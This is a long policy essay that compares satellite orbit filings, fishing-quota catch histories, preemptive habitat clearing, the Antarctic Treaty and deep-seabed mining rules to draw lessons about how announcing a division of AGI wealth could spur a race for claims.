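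A month later the FCC rewrote the rules. Processing rounds became voluntary, and companies that stay out of them get much easier deadlines, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. Those companies no longer post a bond, and their deadlines follow the ITU's pattern, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series Part 1*, but they must avoid interfering with both existing and future systems. Companies that join a round still have six years to launch half their satellites. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series Part 3* puts their starting bond at $10 million, a thousandth of what Amazon had already spent, so the possible loss of priority matters more than the bond to a company of Amazon's size.

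### China's 200,000 satellites

In the last week of December 2025, China filed with the ITU for about 203,000 satellites in 14 networks. Chinascope's *China Submits Record 203,000 Satellite Applications to ITU* reports that two of the networks, CTC-1 and CTC-2, account for 193,428 of them, more than 95 percent. Each would have 96,714 satellites in 3,660 orbital planes. CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that a newly registered national research institute had filed both. They were China's largest filings, but Rwanda had filed for a single network of more than 300,000 satellites in 2021, so CGTN was wrong to call them the largest on record.

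The filings give China only a possible place in line. They do not permit anyone to launch, according to dev.ua's *China wants to deploy a giant constellation of nearly 200,000 satellites*. CTC-1 already included a coordination request, the step that fixes priority, when the ITU posted the documents in its database of filings as received, according to isstracker.pl's *China files ITU paperwork for megaconstellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites*.

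Grey (2026), in *The 200,000-Satellite Filing*, argues that the filings' scale alone rules out a near-term plan to launch, and treats them as a strategic move in a contest over the queue. China's radio regulator describes them as routine, saying that any operator has to file between two and seven years before launch. Altagrove's *China with recent ITU filings for 200000 satellites calls for greater transparency* defends this position.

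Both descriptions can be true, because the rules give anyone who might want the orbits later a reason to file early and claim more than they need. If the 2019 deadlines apply to CTC-1 and CTC-2, China needs one working satellite in each network by about the end of 2032 and about 19,300 in total by the end of 2034. SpaceX, which launches far more satellites than anyone else, has a little over 11,000 in orbit. Most of the Chinese claim will probably lapse, but the ITU cannot begin to reduce it for seven years, and until then later filers have to take it into account.

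### A million data centers

On January 30, 2026, the same day that Amazon asked for more time, SpaceX applied to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centers for AI. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists the exemptions SpaceX requested, including those from the processing round, the bond and every launch deadline. SpaceX, which opposed Amazon's extension, wanted these exemptions for a network about 300 times as large as Amazon's.

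The FCC approved part of SpaceX's application for its Starmind network on November 25 and deferred the rest. SpaceX still has to meet deadlines, but they follow the ITU's slower schedule. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists them. The table shows how fast SpaceX would have to launch to keep the whole claim.

| Deadline | Satellites in orbit | Average launches needed |
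|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | almost none |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 11,000 a year from November 2026 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 a year from November 2035 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 a year from November 2038 |

The first line allows SpaceX to hold a claim to a million places for seven years with one satellite. The last requires about 685 new satellites a day, not counting replacements. Via Satellite's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026) cites a Reuters report that SpaceX warned investors that computing in orbit is unproven and may never be profitable. No Starmind satellite is operating yet. For now the approval, much like the Chinese filings, is closer to an option to build than a construction plan.

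Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation, a research group on space policy, lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centers, five of them American. One of SpaceX's rivals, Starcloud, plans 88,000 satellites and is counting on SpaceX to launch its full-size spacecraft, according to isstracker.pl's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*. When companies must launch on time to keep their claims to frequencies and orbits, SpaceX can affect whether competitors that rely on its rockets keep their claims.

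Starmind also depends less on radio frequencies than earlier networks. Its satellites would communicate mainly by laser, and the FCC approved radio links only as a backup, with no protection from interference, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). The scarce resource is therefore the orbit. The best orbits for solar power follow the line between day and night, where a satellite is almost always in sunlight, and the operators of many planned data centers would want to use them.

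The ITU's queue determines which satellite operators must avoid interfering with others' radio signals. It does not reserve physical room in low orbit, so operators claim that room by putting satellites there, and later operators have to steer around them. Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), calls low orbit "a shared, finite resource" and argues that one country's licensing agency should not make decisions about it alone.

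The FCC has little reason to wait for an international rule. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said Starmind and its competitors would extend America's lead in superintelligence, and Chinese state media have announced plans for a large "Space Cloud" by 2030. Haddock saw that foreign competition limits what an auction inside one country can achieve. If the FCC had auctioned the sunlit orbits to American companies, a winner that waited for the best time to launch would have left room for a Chinese network. A launch deadline doesn't reduce this pressure to launch early, because it only cancels the claims of companies that miss it.

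## Fishing quotas and other rights awarded for past use

Boat owners have sometimes hurried to fish because they expected regulators to divide a fishery according to past catches, so catching more beforehand could win them a bigger share. Unlike satellite operators, who file early because an existing rule rewards it, they were responding to a rule that nobody had written yet. Their behavior is the closest historical parallel to companies and governments expecting that what they hold when AGI arrives will decide how much of its wealth they get.

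### The ordinary race to fish

Regulators often limit how much a whole fleet may catch in a year and close the season when the boats reach the limit. In *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown*, Judge Kleinfeld (1996) cited *Pierson v. Post*, a dispute over a hunted fox, to explain that a fish belongs to whoever catches it first. Each owner therefore has a reason to buy a bigger, faster boat, and the season gets shorter as the fleet speeds up.

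An individual fishing quota gives each holder a percentage of the total allowed catch. The owner of 1 percent of a 10,000-ton limit can land 100 tons at any time in the season, and fishing faster than the other boats doesn't increase that amount.

Alaska's halibut fishery switched to quotas in 1995. *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program* (Pautzke and Oliver, 1997), written by the top staff of the regional council that designed the quotas, describes the fishery before the switch. Off Kodiak, the season shrank from about 150 days in 1970 to fewer than 100 by the end of the decade. By 1990, the fishery opened only three or four times a year, for a day or two each time. Crews went out in dangerous weather, and the gear they lost that year killed almost 2 million pounds of halibut. In the off season, Anchorage shops sold frozen Alaskan halibut for $4.99 a pound next to fresh Canadian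 halibut, caught under quotas, for $10.99. Under Alaska's quotas, the season runs for eight months.

Boats were racing for each year's fish, and the season was already shrinking before the council first acted on limiting entry in 1978, so the short seasons are not evidence that owners were preparing for quotas. An owner who expects quotas has another reason to fish, because this year's catch also earns a claim on the catch of later years. That owner might buy a boat or keep fishing even at a loss.

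### Why owners could guess the rule

Even before an announcement, owners could tell that regulators would probably divide the fish according to past catches. Lynham (2013), in *How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?*, compiled a database of 158 fisheries around the world that had adopted tradable quotas by 2004. Regulators used past catches alone in 54 percent of them, and for at least part of the division in 91 percent. They relied on auctions alone in 3 percent and on equal shares in 6 percent.

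Giving existing owners free quotas wins their support for a change they might otherwise block, and compensates them for money they have put into the fishery. But Beder objects, in a discussion of environmental policy, that this form of grandfathering also gives the most to those who fished hardest. Lynham also lists the concern that fishers who expect such a scheme will start a "race for catch history".

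Iceland's rules explicitly rewarded extra fishing. The country introduced quotas for cod and similar fish in 1984, based on catches in the three previous years. To keep political support for the system, it then let vessels choose a limit on their fishing effort instead of a quota. From 1985 to 1987, vessels that chose the effort limit could increase their later quota share by catching a lot, according to Runolfsson and Arnason in *Initial Allocation of ITQs in the Icelandic Fisheries*. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee recalled vessels leaving the quota system and returning with new shares, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Iceland abolished the option in 1990.

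### Alaska's moving cut-off date

In November 1978, Alaska's council decided that halibut fishing after December 31 would not count if it later limited who could enter the fishery. It dropped the plan the next year, when a renewed treaty with Canada left halibut management to another body. In 1982 it tried again, admitting only people who had fished by 1981, and in 1983 it moved the cutoff to 1982. The White House budget office objected the day before the 1983 season opened. In its letter, the office acknowledged that speculators had entered the fishery because the council had been considering limits since 1978.

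In December 1991 the council finally approved quotas for owners and leaseholders of boats that had landed fish in 1988, 1989 or 1990. The size of a halibut quota depended on landings in the best five years from 1984 to 1990. People who had ignored the 1978 cut-off and kept fishing got quotas, and those who had stayed out because they believed it got nothing.

Pautzke and Oliver explain why the council kept moving the cut-off toward the date of its final decision. Officials disliked setting dates in the past, and government lawyers doubted that such dates were legal. Federal law required long studies and public hearings before the council could close a fishery, so everyone knew that a limit might be coming. In the meantime, Pautzke and Oliver write, fishing "effort pours in".

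The number of owners fishing for halibut rose 57 percent, from 2,479 in 1985 to 3,883 in 1990. The number fishing for sablefish, also sold as black cod, rose from 244 in 1985 to 706 in 1988. It's hard to tell how much of this growth came from people expecting quotas. The value of the halibut catch more than doubled between 1985 and 1990, which would have attracted boats anyway. The council had also stopped work on halibut limits in 1985 and did not add halibut to its quota plan until 1990. In the sablefish fishery, foreign fleets were leaving and a new kind of hook had doubled each boat's fishing power.

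David Bevan, a senior official in Canada's fisheries department, doubted that the effect exists. He told a parliamentary committee that he could not recall owners building up their boats to get a larger quota, and that he thought it would be too risky, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. It may have been risky in Alaska too, because an owner who fished for only one of the counted years received a quota of about a fifth of that year's catch, which might not pay for a boat bought for the purpose. The evidence for anticipatory fishing in Alaska is therefore mostly testimony from officials who watched it, and the number of boats can't be used to measure how much occurred.

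### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

Economists have tested more directly how people respond to an expected rule by studying landowners who expected a restriction instead of a right. The US Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to damage the habitat of an endangered species. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, so landowners can avoid the restrictions by cutting their pines before they are old enough to attract the bird.

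Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, looked for this in data on more than 1,000 North Carolina forest plots, according to the Cato Institute (2003). In a follow-up, Lueck and Michael (2004) report that owners in the 1980s cut their trees younger where restrictions were more likely. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut timber and to clear whole stands.

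There may have been more logging near woodpeckers because they live where the pines are old and ready to sell, but that does not explain why owners cut younger trees. However, Lueck and Michael found little sign of preemptive cutting in the 1990s, and Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, found it among timber companies but not among other private owners. Timber companies probably follow new rules more closely and have more land at stake. In both respects, AI companies are more like timber companies than like a family with a woodlot.

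In 2006 the US Fish and Wildlife Service told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that it was looking for areas to map as protected habitat. Owners immediately began applying to clear their land, according to Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006). The town issued 368 permits for cutting timber in the months after February, largely because owners feared regulation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss*. Some of those owners would have cleared their lots anyway, so 368 is an upper limit on the effect. But the early announcement encouraged clearing, because owners learned which trees were about to become a liability while they could still legally cut them.

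### What an extra catch is worth

Regulators can remove the incentive to build a catch record by counting only years that are already over. That incentive can be strong because the right may be worth much more than the fish. In Alaska, a permanent right to land one pound a year sold for as much as $9, while the fish itself brought about $1.50 a pound.

Suppose an owner can land an extra 10,000 pounds of fish this year, but only by spending $2.50 a pound on crew and fuel. The fish sell for $1.50 a pound, so the owner loses $10,000 on them. If quotas will depend on each owner's average catch over a five-year period that includes this year, the extra catch raises the owner's average by 2,000 pounds. The right to land that much more every year is worth $18,000, so the owner gains $8,000 overall. If the five-year period ended last year, the extra catch earns no quota and the owner loses $10,000.

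The $8,000 comes at the expense of other owners, since a bigger share for one boat means smaller shares for the rest. If all the owners spend more to catch fish under the same total limit, nobody gains, as with the extra saving in Maresca's model.

Using a past cutoff date discourages extra fishing only if owners believe regulators will keep to it. In the example, owners can expect to profit from the extra fishing if they think there is more than a 56 percent chance that regulators will extend the count to include this year. Averaging catches over a longer period also weakens the incentive. With a ten-year average, the same catch would earn a quota worth $9,000, less than the owner lost on the fish.

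Alaska's council used this reasoning when it refused to count fishing done in 1991. It argued that counting it would reward people who had fished more in the hope that the qualifying period would be extended, and would make its future cut-off dates less believable. Fishers who had missed out sued. One had fished for halibut in 1975, every year from 1977 to 1987, and in 1992, but had fished for salmon in the three qualifying years. Kleinfeld's court upheld the cut-off in 1996, agreeing that a later one would have encouraged speculation. But the government had taken until November 1993 to issue the final rule, and the court wrote that the delay "pushed the limits of reasonableness".

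### Control dates

US fishery councils now try to stop speculation with control dates. A council announces that fishing after a certain date may not count if the council later limits entry. The official notice often appears months after that date, so anyone who learns of the plan from the notice is too late to build a record.

The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Summary of Control Dates for Limiting Entry in Pacific Council Managed Fisheries* (2024) lists 15 control dates between 1997 and 2017. The council set one in 2000 for tuna, billfish and sharks because people often rush into a fishery when a new management plan is coming. A control date is a warning that doesn't bind the council, which can later choose a different date or decide against any limit. Boats that fished before the date are not guaranteed a place in the fishery.

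The council's list shows one control date that held and one that didn't, though it doesn't record how often the council kept its dates. Boats that wanted permits for sardines, mackerel and similar fish had to have landed at least 100 metric tons between January 1993 and the control date of November 5, 1997. For boats without a limited-entry permit that caught bottom-dwelling fish, the council announced a control date in November 1999 and then a new one in September 2006. Anyone who had entered between those two dates now counted as having entered before the cutoff.

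Alaska's council announced September 15, 1990, as the control date for its groundfish, crab and halibut fisheries, with "due consideration" for boats already on order or under construction that landed fish by early 1992. According to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Limited Access Management of Federal Fisheries In and Off of Alaska* (1994), the council decided that checking owners' documents for this exception would cost too much. It therefore proposed a later cutoff, admitting every boat that had landed anything between January 1980 and February 9, 1992.

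About 13,500 boats would have qualified, three times as many as fished in 1991. Most of the difference probably comes from counting twelve years of landings, which included many boats that had long since left the fishery. Owners were already buying and selling places under the limit before it took effect. NOAA Fisheries reports that the council moved the start of the period to 1988 after the government raised concerns, but kept the February 1992 cut-off even though it had considered more recent fishing.

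### Announcing a division of AGI wealth

Suppose the United States and China announced talks on sharing the wealth from AGI without saying how they would divide it. Each might reasonably guess that shares would depend on each country's computing power or AI revenue when they signed, since a country with more of either could demand more. Every data center that opened during the talks would then strengthen its owner's claim. A boat that fishes harder under a fixed total catch mostly takes fish from other boats, but extra data centers would also bring AGI closer, so the talks could speed up the race even if they were meant to slow it.

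To avoid this, the first announcement would have to set a cut-off date that had already passed, after which nothing new would count. Governments have accepted a freeze on new claims in Antarctica, but an AI cut-off would immediately face the problem of Alaska's unfinished boats. Companies would ask for credit for data centers under construction on that date, and a generous exception could let in nearly everything they had planned.

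A past cut-off date also becomes less acceptable as the industry changes. A cut-off in 2022 would have given nothing to xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. Fishers who missed the cut-off in Alaska could only sue or buy quota from someone else, because the government could stop them from fishing. No one can similarly stop a country that misses an AI cut-off from developing AI, so it would keep racing unless it had some way to obtain a share.

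Equal shares avoid the problem of inflated records. In Lynham's database, governments later revised 52 percent of the allocations that used auctions and 41 percent of those that used catch history, but none of the 11 that used equal shares. Those 11 are weak evidence about dividing wealth between unequal rivals, because they are so few and most were in fisheries where the boats already had similar catches. Equal shares also require a list of eligible recipients. If governments promised an equal share to every company with a leading AI model, more companies would hurry to build one, and in the Armstrong model extra competitors can make the race more dangerous. The list would therefore also need a past cut-off date.

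## Antarctica and the deep seabed: treaties meant to prevent a race for claims

A treaty can go further than a cut-off date and freeze every claim, so that countries can't gain or lose territory by anything they do afterward. Twelve governments agreed to this for Antarctica in 1959. For the deep seabed, governments instead agreed to a treaty under which the minerals belong to humanity as a whole. Both treaties broke with an older practice of recognizing a claim only where a country controlled the land. European powers had written that practice into an agreement about Africa in 1885.

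### Effective occupation in Africa

Representatives of fourteen states, none of them African, met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885. According to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*, the states wanted free trade and shipping in the Congo basin and free navigation on the Niger.

They also agreed on rules for new claims. Article 34, which Afrolegends' *The Berlin Conference 1884* (2017) reproduces, required any power that took new land on the African coast, or set up a protectorate there, to notify the others so that they could object. Article 35 added what lawyers call effective occupation, the requirement that a power establish enough authority in the coastal regions it occupied to protect existing rights and, where the powers had agreed on it, freedom of trade and transit.

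A flag or an explorer's visit was therefore not enough. A government that expected rivals had to send officials and soldiers before it had much use for the land, just as the farmers in the frontier example settled thirty years too early.

The text had large gaps, however. It covered only the coast, and European powers often claimed land in the interior later without showing that they occupied it, as Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* notes. Britain already had many loosely held claims and feared a rule that applied to all of them, according to the encyclopedia article *Berlin Conference*. British negotiators kept protectorates out of Article 35, so a power could declare one by notice alone.

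Historians disagree about whether the conference sped up colonization. Sybil Crowe argued in a 1942 history of the conference that its rules had little practical effect. Simon Katzenellenbogen took a similar view in *It Didn't Happen at Berlin* (1996), because the powers drew most African borders in later bilateral deals. German East Africa fits this view. While the conference was meeting, the adventurer Carl Peters collected treaties from chiefs in what is now inland Tanzania. The German emperor put the area under his protection the day after the conference closed, though hardly any Germans lived there.

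Godfrey Uzoigwe and others give the Berlin conference more weight because it set terms on which the powers would recognize one another's seizures. Portugal's experience supports their view. Portugal claimed a band of land from Angola to Mozambique, and in 1887 Britain objected that it had not occupied the interior. The Berlin text did not apply so far inland, but Britain used its principle anyway. In response, Portugal hurriedly sent expeditions to occupy the land, and in 1890 Britain forced it to withdraw them.

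European powers controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914. The Berlin Conference can't explain all of this expansion, because France had taken Tunisia and Britain had occupied Egypt before it met. Its rule of effective occupation probably gave powers that were already racing for territory a reason to send people there sooner.

### Rival claims in Antarctica

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica between 1908 and the early 1940s. Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* lists them as Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognized none, but each said it had grounds to make one later.

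It was hard to say what would count as occupying a continent of ice. In 1924 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, held that discovering land gave a country no valid claim unless people then settled it. Governments tried to meet some version of this test. Britain opened bases with post offices on the Antarctic Peninsula in 1944, and Argentina and Chile built their own. All three governments were spending money to hold land that none of them could use. In 1952 Argentines fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The next year British marines pulled down Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island.

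An international research program in 1957 and 1958 gave countries a way to set aside their dispute over territorial claims. Twelve countries ran stations across Antarctica on the understanding that the work would not affect anyone's claims, and the same twelve signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959.

### Article IV, clause by clause

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty turned that understanding into law (United Nations Treaty Series, 1961). Its first paragraph protects every position a government held when it signed.

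- Clause 1(a) says that a country gives up no claim it has already made. This protected the seven claimants.
- Clause 1(b) says that a country neither gives up nor weakens any grounds it has for making a claim. This protected the United States and the Soviet Union.
- Clause 1(c) says that signing does not affect whether a country recognizes anyone else's claim. This protected those who thought all the claims were worthless.

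The second paragraph removes the incentive for countries to use activity in Antarctica to strengthen their claims. Nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can be "a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim", and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

Under the Antarctic Treaty, activity in Antarctica cannot be a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim, which removes three reasons to build stations. A country without a claim cannot gain one by opening a station, and a claimant cannot strengthen its case by opening more. The third protection matters most for a race, since a claimant can leave its land empty without weakening its claim. Russia and China both have stations in the sector that Australia claims, and Australia has no legal need to match them. The United States has run a station at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet, since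 before the treaty. Its work there since the treaty took effect in 1961 has given it no territory.

The weak point is the phrase "while the present Treaty is in force". If the treaty collapsed, governments might again treat possession as ownership, regardless of what the treaty had said. Suppose a station costs 10 and would secure land worth 100 after a collapse. Building it is worthwhile for any government that puts the chance of a collapse above 10 percent.

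Argentina seems to have taken a possibility like this seriously. In the late 1970s it moved families to its Esperanza base and flew in a pregnant woman, who gave birth there in January 1978 to the first person known to have been born in Antarctica. Under Article IV, the birth could not strengthen Argentina's claim. The government may have been thinking of the public at home, or of a time after the treaty.

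### What made the freeze last

The treaty has been in force for 65 years, and no country has left it. One reason is that governments gave up very little by signing. In 1959 nobody knew of anything in Antarctica worth the expense of extracting, apart from the whales and seals offshore. A government that stopped competing for territory lost only the chance of a future gain, and it saved the cost of bases and patrols.

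The treaty's ambiguity also helped. Article IV allows Australia to tell its voters that it owns 42 percent of the continent, and the United States to tell its own that Australia owns none of it. Unclear ownership has caused few of the quarrels that Judge Tompkins feared in *Pierson v. Post*, because researchers do not need to own the ground under a station. Mining would require an authority that could grant exclusive rights and collect taxes, which would immediately reopen the question of who owns the land.

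Governments could also check on each other. The treaty requires all stations and equipment to be "open at all times to inspection" (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2020), and countries with voting rights can send observers anywhere on the continent without asking permission. The treaty bans military bases and weapons tests, and during the Cold War inspections let the United States and the Soviet Union confirm that neither was hiding missiles there.

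### The minerals convention and the mining ban

The prospect of oil and gas tested the arrangement in 1973, when a drilling ship found traces of natural gas under the Ross Sea and the price of oil began to soar. The treaty did not mention minerals. The voting countries agreed to hold off exploring while they negotiated, and in 1988 they adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, including a consensus among the members of a new commission before any area could open.

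The convention could not come into force unless every claimant ratified it. Australia and France announced in 1989 that they would not, and called for a ban on mining instead. Two ships had just spilled oil, the *Bahía Paraíso* off the Antarctic Peninsula and the *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska, and environmental groups were campaigning hard. Some Australian ministers also disliked that the system might let others mine land Australia claimed without paying Australia royalties. The convention never came into force.

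In 1991 the same governments signed a protocol that prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no end date, although people often say it expires in 2048. From that year any voting country can call a conference to review it. A change would then need ratification by all 26 countries that had a vote in 1991, and the ban would stay until binding mining rules were ready to replace it. A country can leave the protocol only if a conference approves a change that does not take effect within three years, and it must give two years' notice.

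The Antarctic Treaty governments responded to the prospect of valuable minerals by adding a ban on mining to the freeze on claims. This is encouraging, but they gave up little, because nobody had found a deposit that could be mined at a profit. Russian ships have since surveyed the seabed for signs of oil and gas. Russia calls this scientific research, which the protocol allows, but the data would be just as useful to an oil company.

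### Stations that earn a vote

Article IV removed the territorial reward for building a station, but a station can still help a country gain a vote under the treaty. The twelve original signatories always have a vote. A country that joins later has one only while it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. The voting countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

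The number of voting countries doubled from 13 in 1980 to 26 in 1991, almost exactly the period of the minerals negotiations. China joined the treaty in 1983, opened its first station in February 1985 and had a vote by October. Like many newcomers, it built on King George Island, which is easy to reach from South America and is now crowded with national stations. A government that wanted only good science would have had little reason to build another station there.

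Some of these countries would have gone to Antarctica anyway as they grew richer, and others wanted a say in how a small group of countries ran the continent. The timing still suggests that governments built stations partly to get a vote before anyone divided the minerals. The incentive was limited, because a country with one station has the same vote as a country with several. In 1990 the Netherlands got a vote without building a station, by doing research at a Polish one. But if talks on AGI wealth admitted only countries with substantial AI research, governments would have the same reason to start some, and AI research is riskier than an extra weather station.

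### The common heritage of humankind

Companies would like to sell the nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese found in nodules on the deep seabed. These potato-sized lumps lie on the floor of the Pacific, mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between Hawaii and Mexico. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that countries with the technology would divide the ocean floor among themselves. He proposed making it the common heritage of humankind.

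The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applied the idea to all seabed beyond national jurisdiction. As the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) explains, no state may claim sovereignty there, much as under the Outer Space Treaty, and states must share the financial benefits fairly, with special attention to developing countries. A company can explore or mine only under a contract with the International Seabed Authority, a body in Jamaica to which all parties to the convention belong.

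The rule prevents a race for territory, but companies can still race for good sites because the Authority considers applications in the order they arrive. To stop the first applicants from taking all the best nodules, the convention created reserved areas. A company from an industrial country must propose an area large enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value, and hand over its survey data on both. The Authority chooses which part the company gets and keeps the other for developing countries or for the Enterprise, the Authority's own planned mining company. If a company split a site worth 100 into parts worth 70 and 30, it could expect to receive the 30, so it does best by dividing evenly.

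Developing countries rarely have the money to mine a reserved area, but the rules let them sponsor a company that does. Two of the contracts for reserved areas belong to Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), which Nauru sponsors, and Tonga Offshore Mining (TOML), which Tonga sponsors. The Canadian firm The Metals Company owns both companies.

### Buying off the pioneers and the industrial states

By 1982 several companies and governments had spent heavily looking for nodules. The United States and other industrial countries had passed laws that let their companies mine without an international treaty, so these investors could have ignored the new system. The negotiators offered them special rights as "pioneer investors". To qualify, an investor from an industrial country had to have spent at least $30 million before January 1, 1983, a tenth of it on surveying a particular area. It then got the exclusive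 right to explore up to 150,000 square kilometers, about the area of the state of Georgia, and priority over later applicants when mining began.

This was grandfathering, but the cut-off date was still eight months away when the conference adopted the text in April 1982, so a company that had spent $25 million could still qualify by spending another $5 million. Developing countries had until 1985. Seven pioneers eventually registered, all with government backing. The American-led consortia could not register because an investor's home country had to sign the convention.

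President Ronald Reagan had refused to sign, largely because of the seabed rules, and most other industrial countries also stayed out. A second agreement in 1994 rewrote the parts they disliked. It removed limits on how much metal companies could take from the seabed and ended the duty to sell mining technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries. It also ended the Enterprise's guaranteed funding and let groups of states, including major consumers and investors, block decisions in the Authority's Council. It guaranteed the country with the world's largest economy a Council seat whenever it wanted one.

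These concessions brought in Germany, Japan, Britain and most of the rest, but undid much of what developing countries had won in 1982. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention, so the United States has not joined. The Council seat is still available to it. When the Authority elected new Council members in July 2026, Italy agreed to step aside if the United States ever joined.

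### The American order of April 2025

The Authority has issued rules for exploration but has never finished its rules for mining. The 1994 agreement lets a country that wants to sponsor a mine demand that the Authority finish them within two years. Nauru did so in 2021 on behalf of NORI, and the Authority missed the 2023 deadline.

In March 2025 The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary would instead seek permission from the United States, under a 1980 law that hardly anyone had used since the 1980s. On April 24, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14285* (2025), which tells agencies to speed up permits, including those for international waters. The order cites the need for minerals "independent of foreign adversary control". It also asks officials to study whether an international benefit-sharing arrangement is feasible, according to Akin's *Unleashing America's Offshore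 Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025).

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) handles the applications. Under the 1980 law, the first company to file a substantially complete application has priority for an area, which makes the system a queue like the one for satellite orbits. Other companies soon applied. NOAA received an application for the Clarion-Clipperton Zone from American Metal Resources on August 7, 2025, and another from SeaX three days later. Schuler (2026) reports in *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* that Deep Sea Minerals Corp. passed an early check in June 2026.

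Companies working under the Authority have meanwhile slowed down. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many spent much less on exploration than planned and blamed the lack of mining rules. The order therefore seems to have revived a race that the treaty had almost stopped. But an application costs far less than a mine, and some of the new applications may be the seabed's equivalent of paper satellites.

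The Metals Company is furthest ahead. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration license and a mining permit together, and The Metals Company did so in March. NOAA opened the application to public comment in August and scheduled a hearing for October 13 (NOAA, *Deep Seabed Mining*, 2026). On September 30, conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification of an exploration application from the company, a step short of a license. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) calls it the first such certification since Trump took office. On November 9 the company said it expected a decision on its license and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

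The government has an easier task in American waters, where nobody disputes its claim. In November it awarded its first deep-sea mining exploration leases there. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. The low price suggests that the minerals are still a risky investment.

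### The Authority's response

Antsygina's *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted* points out that the areas The Metals Company wants from the United States overlap substantially with those its subsidiaries already hold from the Authority. So the company has a claim under each system and can use whichever becomes profitable first. Applications under American law also cover about 80,000 square kilometers that the Authority had reserved for the Enterprise.

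The United States never joined the convention, so the Authority can put pressure only on its own members and contractors. In 2025 the Authority's Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The inquiry soon focused on NORI and TOML, and both sued. In July 2026 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea let the inquiry continue but required the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026). The Metals Company (2026) welcomed the decision and said investors had put money into the seabed expecting predictable rules.

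Days later the Council extended NORI's contract by five years. Several members insisted that this did not clear the company, and the Authority can still suspend or end the contract if it finds serious and deliberate violations. TOML's contract runs out in January 2027, which will give the Council an earlier chance to act. But canceling a contract is a weak threat against a company that may soon have an American permit for the same area. If the Authority then gave the area to someone else, two companies could have rights to the same nodules.

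In July, members could not even agree on whether to ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion about mining outside the treaty. Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a pause, while others want the mining rules finished quickly.

### Why the Antarctic promise was easier to keep

Every country that could have started a serious race for Antarctica, including both superpowers, joined the treaty at the start, and none of them could make money by breaking it. On the seabed, the United States had the most to gain from acting alone, and it never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It holds that the convention therefore does not bind it, but Leticia Carvalho, who heads the International Seabed Authority, says that unilateral mining would violate international law.

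Better monitoring would not have helped, because the Authority knew what The Metals Company intended before the company applied, but had no way to make the plan unprofitable. Antarctic inspectors can visit any station, but a company mining the high seas is even easier to catch, because it publishes its application and then has to keep a large ship above the site for months.

Rising metal prices do not explain the timing well either, since nickel was cheaper when Trump signed the order than it had been two years earlier. But Washington had grown more afraid of depending on China, which dominates the processing of nickel and cobalt. A larger share of the Authority's royalties would have done little to ease that fear, just as a share of AI profits would not reassure a government afraid of a rival's power.

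The Authority's members do have some means of enforcement, if they use them. The convention forbids them to recognize rights to seabed minerals obtained outside its rules. The Metals Company also depends on foreign partners. Allseas, which owns the ship that would collect the nodules, is based in Switzerland, a party to the convention.

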